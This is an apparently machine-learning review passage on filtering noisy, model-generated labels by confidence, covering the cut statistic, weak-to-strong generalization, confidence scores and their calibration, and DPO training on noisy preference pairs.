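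In 2025, several experiments trained language models to solve contest mathematics. On the AIME, a high-school competition, training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave a score of 56.7%, while training on the full 59,000 from which they were chosen gave 53.3%. On the hardest AIME questions, training on a different set of 1,000 examples gave 28.4%, and training on a million gave 64.9%. The selection favoured difficult problems, so these experiments don't test confidence filtering. They show, however, that a small set can be enough for the average question but far too small for the hard ones.

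### Ranking labels by their neighbours

In 2022, Lang and colleagues published the most thorough early test of this trade-off. Their labels came mostly from rough rules, such as calling a review positive if it contains the word "good", and a *label model* combined the rules' votes into one label per example. They describe choosing β as a trade-off between precision and coverage, and compared two ways of ranking the labels.

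The first way uses the label model's uncertainty. If the model gives class k the probability pₖ, the entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and 0.69 when two classes have probability 0.5 each. The filter keeps the labels with the lowest entropy. With two classes, ranking labels from lowest to highest entropy gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest top probability.

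The second is the *cut statistic*, an older method for finding mislabelled examples that ignores the labeller's confidence and looks at the labels of similar examples:

1. A pretrained model such as BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
2. The method links each example to its 20 nearest neighbours and gives closer neighbours more weight.
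3. It adds up the weights of the links to neighbours with a different label. These are the "cut" links.
4. It compares this total J with the mean μ and standard deviation σ that would result if the same labels were scattered at random, which gives a score Z = (J−μ)/σ.
5. The filter keeps the fraction β with the lowest scores.

Suppose half of all reviews are labelled "positive", and one positive review has 20 equally close neighbours. If labels were random, an average of 10 neighbours would have a different label, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If only 2 do, the review's score is −3.6. For a label that only 10% of examples have, an average of 18 neighbours would differ by chance. An example with this label would score −6.0 even if 10 of its 20 neighbours disagreed, and would rank as more reliable than the positive review. Comparing disagreement with chance therefore gives rare classes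 some protection.

On Yelp restaurant reviews, the cut statistic selected more accurate labels than entropy did for all five label models that Lang and colleagues tried. Its advantage was largest for simple majority voting, perhaps because a vote counts as unanimous when only one rule applies.

### What the cut gained on WRENCH

To find out whether cleaner labels also produced better students, Lang and colleagues used WRENCH, a benchmark for learning from rough labelling rules. They combined seven text datasets, five label models and two pretrained students, BERT and RoBERTa, which makes 70 cases. For each case they trained students with β = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and chose the β that did best on a validation set with true labels. They kept all other settings as they were for β = 1.0. These are some of the test accuracies, averaged over five runs:

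| Dataset | Label model | Student | All labels | With the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemEval (relations in text) | Data Programming | BERT | 72.0% | 91.1% |
| TREC (types of question) | MeTaL | RoBERTa | 55.4% | 69.7% |
| Yelp (reviews) | Data Programming | BERT | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | Majority vote | BERT | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| AGNews (news topics) | Majority vote | BERT | 86.6% | 86.3% |
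| YouTube (spam) | Data Programming | RoBERTa | 94.1% | 93.0% |

The cut improved accuracy in 61 of the 70 cases, by up to 19 points, and the average change over all cases was +3.65 points. This comparison favors filtering, because β = 1.0 (no filtering) was among the options, so the filter could lower accuracy only when the wrong β was chosen using the validation set. Without a validation set, the best single choice was β = 0.6, with a median gain of 1.7 points. The validation sets averaged over 2,500 examples, but 100 were enough for broadly similar gains.

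The largest gain came on one of the smallest datasets, SemEval, which has only 1,749 training examples. Results on AGNews, which has 96,000, changed by less than 2 points in either direction. Dataset size is evidently a poor guide to whether filtering will help, at least with a pretrained student that can learn a task from few examples. However, in the examples that Lang and colleagues plotted, students trained on very small fractions of the labels did worse than those trained on all of them. They overfitted, and the kept labels could be badly unbalanced between classes.

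The quality of the ranking also mattered. On IMDb, a BERT model already trained on another sentiment dataset ranked the labels much better than ordinary BERT. With this ranking, the accuracy of the same kind of student rose from 81.9% to 87.2%.

### A theorem with a penalty for lost classes

Lang and colleagues also proved a version of the exchange rate. Let α be the share of positive labels that are wrong and γ the share of negative labels that are wrong. The student's error, averaged over the two classes, exceeds the best achievable error by at most an amount that grows roughly as

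1/(1−α−γ) × √( (V + ln(1/δ)) / (n × coverage × share of the rarer label) )

where V measures the student's flexibility. If α and γ both equal η and the classes stay in balance, what counts is again n × coverage × (1−2η)², so the break-even rule is the same.

The bound also depends on the rarer label's share of the data. Suppose a filter keeps 5,000 of 10,000 labels that were evenly split between two classes, and only 500 of those it keeps belong to one class. The product under the square root, the number of labels times the rarer label's share, falls from 5,000 to 500. If the original noise rate was 30%, the bound gets worse even if every remaining label is correct. Ranking each class separately would avoid this, but the developer would need to know roughly how common each class is.

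The theorem requires the labeller's mistakes to be unrelated to the student's input within each true class. Lang and colleagues have in mind a labeller that uses a radiologist's notes and a student that uses only the X-ray. A confusing sentence in the notes may not come with a confusing image, so the errors look random given only the image. The assumption is much harder to defend when the labeller and student use the same text or image, as is usual with model-generated labels.

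### How students correct their labellers

Wrong labels and discarded examples can harm a pretrained student less than the discussion so far has assumed. Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse *pseudolabel correction*, where the student makes fewer mistakes than its labels contain, and *coverage expansion*, where it does well on kinds of examples that had no labels.

Both effects depend on the examples' neighbours, which could be paraphrases of the same review. If the student tends to give similar texts the same answer, and a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student cannot copy the wrong label without also getting many of the neighbours wrong. It therefore fits the training data better by ignoring the wrong label. For the same reason, the student tends to classify an unlabelled review correctly if enough of its neighbours have correct labels.

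A number c measures how well the two groups are connected. If c is 0.5, any large enough set of correctly labelled examples that matters for the proof has neighbours among at least half as large a share of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and under some further conditions, the theorem is

student's true error ≤ its disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

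where α is now the labels' error rate within one true class. With c = 0, this is the obvious worst case, in which the two kinds of error add up. If c is above two thirds, the last term is negative, and the student must be closer to the truth than to its labels.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb with a crude labeller. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model. Each student error below is the highest of five runs.

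| True class | Wrong labels | Student's error where labels existed | Student's error where there were none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews, where the measured c was 0.85, but none on balance on positive reviews, where c was 0.50. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible". A student that only counted words could have matched every label by looking for those two words, and would have corrected no errors and learned nothing about other reviews.

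Coverage expansion makes filtering less harmful, since the student may get the dropped examples right anyway, but correction makes it less useful, since the student may already ignore many of the wrong labels. The 2022 experiments provide some evidence on which effect is stronger. Filtering helped in most cases, even though the same pretrained model usually ranked the labels and served as the starting point for the student, which could therefore in principle have made the same corrections unaided.

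*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected difference in error between student and labeller depends on how far the two disagree, so a student that copies its labeller perfectly gains nothing. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in one class of simple networks the student's error can scale as the square of the labeller's, in which case halving the labeller's error would cut the student's to a quarter. The paper also identifies conditions where the improvement is smaller or disappears.

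*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a small image network that learns from a simpler one. With abundant data, the student corrects labels early in training, but training for too long can undo some of the benefit. When data is scarce, the student overfits, and the number of examples determines whether the overfitting is harmful. A filter that removes too many labels could therefore make harmless overfitting harmful.

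Having fewer labels can also protect a student from its labeller's errors. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), student and labeller are linear models of the same size, trained by the same method until they fit their data exactly. The student can still outperform the labeller. With only m labels, its solution must lie in an m-dimensional space, so it cannot fully reproduce the labeller and its mistakes. The exchange rate assumes that extra labels of the same quality always help, but in this setting they may let the student copy more of the labeller's errors.

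## When does a model's confidence point to its wrong labels?

A model's confidence points to its wrong labels when the model is unsure about the examples it gets wrong. If it makes the same mistake every time, its token probabilities, the agreement between its repeated answers and its stated confidence all tend to be high, so a filter keeps the wrong label. How often this happens depends on the labeller, the prompt and the formula for the confidence score, so a developer has to test each combination on labels that people have checked.

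### Six ways to score a label

The confidence score that takes the least compute is the probability that the labeller assigned to its own answer. If the answer is "delivery van" and its two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the score is their product, 0.54. Such products shrink as answers get longer, so many developers average the log-probabilities instead. Here the average is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.6)/2 = −0.31, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.735. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (2026) used this average to filter machine transcripts of police radio, dropping any that scored below −1, or a typical token probability of 0.37. *Perplexity* is the reciprocal of the typical token probability (1/0.735 = 1.36), so lower perplexity means higher confidence.

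Entropy depends on how the labeller spreads its probability over all the possible labels. Suppose it gives "plane" a probability of 0.6 for two photographs. For the first, the remaining 0.4 goes to "car", and for the second, "car" and "book" get 0.2 each. The entropy is 0.67 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so an entropy filter would drop the second photograph before the first. A filter based on the *margin*, which is the gap between the two highest log-probabilities, would do the opposite, because the margin is 0.41 for the first and 1.10 for the second.

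Self-consistency measures confidence without using the model's probabilities. The developer samples several answers with some randomness and takes the share that match the most common one. If seven of ten answers are "plane", the score is 0.7. Such scores take few values, so ties are common. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, had GPT-4 label each text five times for distorted patterns of thinking. With the less random of two settings, at least one label recurred in all five runs for over 90% of the texts. A filter meant to keep half of those labels would mostly be choosing among labels with the same score.

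The labeller can also state its confidence as a percentage, or the developer can ask it whether the label is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Stated percentages are often crude. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the percentages stated by chat models without reasoning were multiples of five. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%. Agreement between five sampled answers identified the model's errors much better than its stated confidence did.

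Agreement between different labellers is another signal. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) tested three models on three social science tasks and added up the margins of the models that chose the same label. This method was best on average at finding wrong labels, but it did worse than a single model's margin in three of the nine combinations of model and task. A single model's margin beat the top token's probability in six of the nine.

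Finally, a developer can train a small classifier to predict whether an answer is right from the labeller's activations, the numbers the network computes as it answers. This requires some checked labels. On trivia questions in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), such a classifier gave better confidence estimates than either kind of self-assessment for all three models. On school maths problems, one model's stated confidence was slightly better than the classifier's estimates.

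| Score | Access needed | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability or margin | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Entropy over labels | Probability of every possible label | Almost none for one-token labels |
| Self-consistency | Answers only | Several more answers per example |
| Stated confidence | Answers only, or the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | One short question per example |
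| Agreement between labellers | Other models' answers | One answer per added model |
| Classifier on activations | The labeller's weights and some checked labels | Little after training |

Self-consistency can take much more compute than its reported overhead suggests. Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, estimate that generating nine answers for each of 50,000 examples takes 95 GPU-hours and comparing them takes another 4.4. They count only the comparison as filtering overhead, which puts it at 4–5%. But filtering by token probability would need only one answer per example, or about 11 GPU-hours, so self-consistency takes roughly nine times as much compute overall.

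### Testing a score before training a student

To test a confidence score, the developer has people check a random sample of the labels, then sorts the sample by confidence. The developer then plots the label precision of the most confident 90%, the most confident 80% and so on, as Sumers and colleagues did for the Playhouse labels. If the score is useful, precision rises as the retained fraction shrinks.

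Checking about 200 labels is enough to tell whether keeping the more confident half makes the labels much cleaner, but not exactly where to set the cutoff. If 80% of the labels are correct, the measured precision of the most confident 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points, while that of the most confident 20 has a standard error of 9.

The AUC summarises the ranking in one number, which makes scores easier to compare, but the curve shows where the gain comes from. Published AUCs are not always comparable. Farr and colleagues plot the share of wrong labels found against the share of all labels checked, so even a perfect ranking has an AUC below 1. On one of their tasks, GPT-4o got 22.6% of the labels wrong, which makes the highest possible AUC 0.89.

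A calibration test cannot replace either measure. In the invented example below, two scores rate the same 100 labels, of which 75 are correct.

| | Score A | Score B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in the top 50 labels | 80% | 99% |
| Correct in the top 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Confidence in the bottom 50 labels | 70% | 95% |
| Correct in the bottom 50 | 35 | 27 |
| AUC | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, but keeping only the half of the labels it scores highest raises accuracy from 75% to just 80%. Score B is badly overconfident about the bottom half, yet the same cut raises accuracy to 96%. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a similar conflict in real scores, where the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

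Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that AUCs on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it would have required discarding about 28%. If those answers were training labels, filtering to a 5% error rate at an AUC of 0.71 would leave about 38 of every 100. By the break-even rule for random noise, this filtering would still help with two classes, but not with ten.

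### Three tests on real labels

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, had a small language model solve maths problems without known answers. A copy of the model, trained on 200 problems with known answers, judged each solution "true" or "false", and the original model learned from the solutions judged true. They then checked how precision changed as they dropped the least confident judgements. Precision stayed almost flat when they measured confidence by the probability of the final token. When they used entropy instead, precision rose sharply, but only after they had dropped about 90% of the solutions. They found the same pattern with a larger model that wrote short programs to answer questions about images.

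This is odd because entropy and top probability always give the same ranking when there are only two possible answers. The rankings probably differ because Kato and colleagues computed entropy over the model's whole vocabulary. If the judge gives "true" 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over a hundred unrelated tokens, the entropy is 0.79. If it gives "true" 0.85 and "false" 0.15, the entropy is only 0.42, so entropy ranks the second label as more confident despite its lower top probability. Stray probability on unrelated tokens may indicate that the judge has trouble assessing a solution, though the experiments do not test this. The flat curve is a failure of ranking rather than of calibration, as Kato and colleagues suggest, so rescaling the probabilities would not fix it.

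The effect on the student was less clear than the effect on precision. On the maths problems, the student's accuracy was 27.4% when trained on all 34,731 solutions judged true and 30.1% when trained on the 2,911 that passed the entropy filter. The test had only 500 problems, so the difference could be due to chance. On the image questions, filtering the full pool raised accuracy from 53.6% to 54.1%. Filtering a pool a tenth of the size left only 338 solutions, and accuracy fell from 53.4% to 52.2%.

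Raw probabilities did much better in Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, choose the better of two answers in a set of 80,000 pairs, and measured confidence by the margin between the two verdicts:

c = |ln p(A) − ln p(B)|

A 70–30 split gives a margin of 0.85 and a 95–5 split gives 2.94. Wrong choices clustered at small margins, and accuracy rose steeply as the margin grew.

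Zhu and colleagues have the model reconsider its uncertain labels instead of dropping them. Reconsidering every pair raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%. Reconsidering only pairs with a margin below 5, or odds of less than 148 to 1, still gave 81.1%. With two options, the margin ranks labels in the same order as the top probability, so the formula can't explain why probability worked here and failed for Kato and colleagues. The model and the task must matter too. Judging a whole chain of reasoning after training on 200 examples may be harder than comparing two answers.

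Stoisser and colleagues combined two signals. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether switching off one gene would push another gene's activity up, push it down or leave it unchanged. For each of 48,000 questions they took one answer with its reasoning, r₀, and compared it with eight randomly sampled ones:

uncertainty = (2/8) × Σᵢ (1 − similarity(r₀, rᵢ)) × perplexity(r₀)

Within each of the three classes, they kept the 10% with the lowest uncertainty. The student reached 57% accuracy when trained on this tenth, 52% on all 48,000 and 48% on a random tenth. The random tenth is the control that the Playhouse experiment lacked. It suggests that using less data lowered accuracy by 4 points and that choosing the least uncertain labels raised it by 9.

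Surprisingly, the selected labels were only slightly more accurate than the full set, at 45% compared with 42%. The break-even rule predicts a clear loss from such a cut. Perhaps 4,800 examples were enough for the student and the selected ones contained better reasoning even when their final answers were wrong. The exact accuracy is uncertain because another table in the study gives 25% and 22% for what appear to be the same labels, but the gain is 3 points in both tables.

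The scores were also not comparable between classes. When Stoisser and colleagues kept the least uncertain tenth of all labels, instead of a tenth of each class, accuracy fell from 22% to 16%. The overall cut apparently favoured "up" and "down" labels, although most genes do not change. Consistency alone gave 24% accuracy, and combining the signals raised this only to 25%. The same formula barely helped with Qwen3-32B as the labeller, where the least uncertain tenth was 50% accurate, compared with 49% for all labels.

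### What the prompt changes

Farr and colleagues warn that restricting a model to set answers can produce confident answers without the knowledge to support them. Suppose the labeller cannot identify a toy and gives "plane" a probability of 0.05, "car" 0.01 and the rest to words outside the task. If the program accepts only "plane" or "car" and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the label becomes "plane" with a confidence of 0.83. Instructions alone may not restrict a model to the set answers. Sharma and colleagues gave their models a list of ten distortions and still got labels that weren't on it.

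A prompt can instead let the labeller answer "none of these" or "I don't know", which removes some doubtful labels before any scoring. The labeller may rarely use the option, because training tends to reward guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

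Self-consistency can detect guesses if they vary between samples, but the prompt may lead the model to the same guess each time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had come from the order of the options. Shuffling the options between samples would make such guesses disagree.

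Worked examples have inconsistent effects. In the Playhouse they made Flamingo's confidence far more useful for filtering, but *FewMMBench* found no consistent improvement in calibration. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* tested three models with three worked examples, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and success (lower is better). The score for stated confidence improved slightly for every model on maths problems. It got worse for every model on trivia, since examples can show a model what answers should look like without teaching it which facts it knows. One model's trivia score rose from 0.246 to 0.272.

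### Reasoning and preference tuning

Asking a labeller to reason before it answers often makes its labels more accurate but its token probabilities less informative. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured this in vision-language models, using a ranking score that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with and without a prompt to reason, and for a version trained to reason.

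| Task | Score | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pet breeds | Token probability | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Pet breeds | Self-consistency | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Visual maths | Token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Visual maths | Self-consistency | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

A model's reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the final answer. If it ends with "so the length must be 3 inches", the token "3" is almost certain to follow, whether or not it is right. To test this, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. On questions that need outside knowledge, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

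Reasoning improved self-consistency on visual maths but worsened it on pet breeds, where the labels also became slightly less accurate. Many labelling jobs resemble naming the breed in a photograph. For those, a direct answer scored by token probability looks like the better choice, and it also takes less compute.

Althoubi found a more extreme change in Qwen3-8B, a language model that can run with reasoning on or off. A higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off, but an error with reasoning on. Reasoning also made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. The chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% on one set of maths problems, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. The model made fewer errors with reasoning on, so this doesn't mean that reasoning makes the labels worse overall, but the remaining errors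 are harder to detect with self-consistency.

Studies conflict on whether reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more reliable. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident when they assessed how confident experts were in climate and health claims. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning increased the calibration error on wrongly answered questions by 7 percentage points for o3-mini but only 2 for Claude. But *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that on tasks with several solutions, long reasoning lowered confidence and made it track task difficulty more closely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* also found a stronger link between stated confidence and correctness in reasoning models.

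Training a model to follow instructions and give responses users prefer usually makes it overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 15.8 percentage points. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, whose gap grew from 6 points to 42. They did not measure the effect of preference tuning separately from the rest of the training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also worsens overconfidence.

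Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining, so a developer who asks a labeller to check its own labels can present each one as the user's suggestion.

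These results on tuning measure calibration. They are a good reason not to reuse one model's threshold, such as 0.9, with another model, but they do not show that tuned models are worse at ranking their labels.

### Errors the labeller makes every time

One of the texts that Sharma and colleagues used came from the mother of a five-year-old girl who heard voices. Given the same prompt and setting, GPT-4 labelled it "personalization" (taking undue blame) in all five runs, while GPT-4o labelled it "no distortion" in all five. Both labels have a perfect self-consistency score, but at least one is wrong. Experts showed no clear overall preference between the models' labels and the original human ones.

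Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 random samples. They measured how well several scores distinguished these errors from correct answers, and did the same for errors that varied between samples. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Score | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
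| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking whether the answer is correct | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Agreement in meaning between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Classifiers on two models' activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Among the scores that need no training, agreement between samples was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples, but it did worse than chance on errors that repeated. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. A stronger labeller may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but have a larger share of them pass the filter.

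After low-confidence labels are dropped, a more accurate model can leave a less accurate training set than a weaker one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on questions about company finances and counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%. It was confident in 82% of its answers, but 19% of all its answers were both confident and wrong, so keeping only the confident ones would raise accuracy to about 77%. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 60.1% of the time. It was confident in 36% of its answers, and 5% of all its answers were both confident and wrong, so the same filter would raise its accuracy to about 86%, though it would leave less than half as many labels as Qwen3-8B.

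The errors left in those filtered sets would all be ones the labeller makes consistently, which a student model tends to copy. Confidence filtering therefore removes the less harmful mistakes first, and a stricter cutoff doesn't help when the remaining wrong labels score as high as the correct ones.

Some of these errors can be detected using information from outside the labeller's own answers, such as the labels of similar examples, which the cut statistic compares. *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) tracked how often a model's label for an image changed during training. Among high-confidence labels for bird photographs, 93% of the stable ones were correct, compared with 71% of the unstable ones.

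Another model can also help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 87% is higher than the 9.6% partly because it covers only models that had already failed, and partly because wrong answers match more easily when there are few options. Choosing very good labellers does not ensure independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer.

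Confident errors do not always harm the student. In *MILES* (2026), a system used self-consistent answers as labels to learn which stored instructions to use on maths problems. Removing the labels that were confident but wrong made no detectable difference on problems from the 2025 AIME. Many of the wrong solutions still contained sound steps that the system could learn from, but these steps would not help a student that learns only the final label.

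## Does filtering help when the labels are preferences between answers?

Dropping low-confidence preference labels helps when low confidence means the label is probably wrong. A controlled experiment from 2024 was designed so that this was true for two of its three kinds of noise, and removing over half of the labels consistently improved the student. Later studies used confidence scores that a developer could obtain in practice. Their results range from large gains to almost none, and one method deliberately keeps the pairs that look uncertain.

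### From a reward gap to a confidence

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Because the label has only two possible values, it can be wrong but not irrelevant, so label accuracy equals label precision.

Preference labels are often incorrect. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often these labels disagree with a trusted reference. On one set of questions, the disagreement rate was 19–37% for crowd workers and 15–34% for language models.

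Many developers get preference labels from a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a confidence:

confidence that A is better than B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If one summary scores 2.4 and another 1.0, the gap is 1.4 and the confidence is 1/(1 + 0.247), or 0.80. Equal scores give a confidence of 0.5, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99.

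The student in most of these studies learns by *direct preference optimization* (DPO). For a pair with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, training minimises

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where π is the probability that the student gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training began, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the student makes w more likely relative to l, so a flipped label trains it towards the worse answer. The expression inside σ works like a reward gap of the student's own, and researchers call it the *implicit* reward gap.

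### A controlled test with three kinds of noise

To know which labels were wrong, Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. The student was T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model that was already small and old in 2024. Its two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue.

1. The student first learned each task from examples. This version was the starting model.
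2. The starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs.
3. The reward model determined the better answer in each pair, and a noise procedure made some of the labels wrong.
4. The student trained on the noisy labels with DPO.
5. The reward model compared the trained student's answers to new prompts with the starting model's. The student's *win rate* is the share of prompts on which its answer scored higher.

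The first noise procedure flips each label with the same probability. The second, which Gao and colleagues call stochastic noise, imitates people who judge inconsistently. It picks the better answer with probability σ(gap/γ), so the labels for close pairs are nearly random. The third imitates an imperfect reward model by adding a normally distributed random error to each answer's score and then picking the answer with the higher total.

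For summaries, an overall noise rate of 20% took a γ of 0.9 for stochastic noise and a standard deviation of 1.55 for Gaussian noise. Those settings imply the following chances that a label is wrong:

| Reward gap | Confidence | Random noise | Stochastic noise | Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 20% | 44% | 46% |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 20% | 18% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 20% | 3% | 9% |

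Without filtering, each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 percentage points up to a noise rate of 30%, and by 20 to 30 points above 40%. The student still beat the starting model more than half the time when 45% of the labels were wrong.

When applied at the same rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. This is surprising because random noise also flips pairs in which one answer is far better, so it might be expected to do more harm. Perhaps those flips did little damage because many similar, correctly labeled pairs outweighed them.

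### What the filter removed

Gao and colleagues then dropped every pair whose Bradley-Terry confidence was below a threshold, without replacing the lost data.

| Noise | Threshold 0.8 (over half the pairs removed) | Threshold 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No improvement | Worse |
| Stochastic | Better at every noise rate, on both tasks | Worse |
| Gaussian | Better at every noise rate, on both tasks | Worse |

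The noise rates of the remaining labels explain the results at 0.8. Under random noise, close pairs are no more likely than clear ones to have wrong labels, so the filter left the noise rate unchanged. Under the other two kinds of noise, wrong labels are concentrated among the close pairs, and the filter removed many of them. At 0.99, the filter left too little data, regardless of how clean it was.

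The random-noise result is also a control, because the student there trained on the same clear pairs, with the same loss of data, and did not improve. The gains under stochastic and Gaussian noise therefore probably came from the lower noise rate, since neither a smaller dataset nor a larger average gap was enough to help. Gao and colleagues also tried two common ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, and neither helped. One was a larger β, which keeps the student nearer to the starting model, and the other was more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

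Checking a small sample of labels before training can show whether dropping close pairs is likely to help. If close pairs and clear pairs have the same error rate, dropping the close ones will only lose data.

### A confidence score that real pipelines lack

The confidence scores in this experiment came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels. When γ is 1, the Bradley-Terry confidence is exactly the probability that a label with stochastic noise is correct, and the γ of 0.9 used for summaries at 20% noise is close to 1. No developer has such a score, because a developer who had that reward model would use it to label the pairs.

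The filter must also have used only the size of the quality gap between the two answers, not which answer the label favoured. If it had compared the label with the true preference, it would have found every flipped label, including those flipped by random noise. Low confidence therefore always meant a near-tie in this experiment, so the filter could not drop a pair in which one answer was clearly better but the difference was hard to see.

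A real reward model has to compute confidence from its own imperfect scores. With the Gaussian errors from the table above, a pair with a true gap of only 0.2 would have a measured gap above 1.39 in one direction or the other 53% of the time. Those pairs would pass a threshold of 0.8, and 44% of them would have the wrong label. The filter with access to the true scores removes every pair with a true gap this small.

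A labeller's own confidence can still be useful, as in the CAMEL experiments, where wrong choices had small margins. But it may work much less well than the score used in the controlled experiment.

### Filtering with confidence scores that developers have

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested filtering by annotators' own confidence ratings on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons with about four human votes each. They removed the votes that annotators had marked "not confident" or "random guess" and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO. They also estimated each annotator's reliability from how annotators agreed with one another, and used these estimates to choose labels and discard ties. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects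 for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All votes, counted equally | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Low-confidence votes removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Labels based on annotator reliability | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |

Removing low-confidence votes gave modest gains on two measures and a slight loss on the third. The two benchmarks had only 805 and 500 prompts, so all of these changes could be due to chance. The filter also removed only 1,712 of 41,844 votes, because annotators were "absolutely" or "fairly" confident in the other 96%. Most of the affected comparisons probably kept their other votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed half of the labels.

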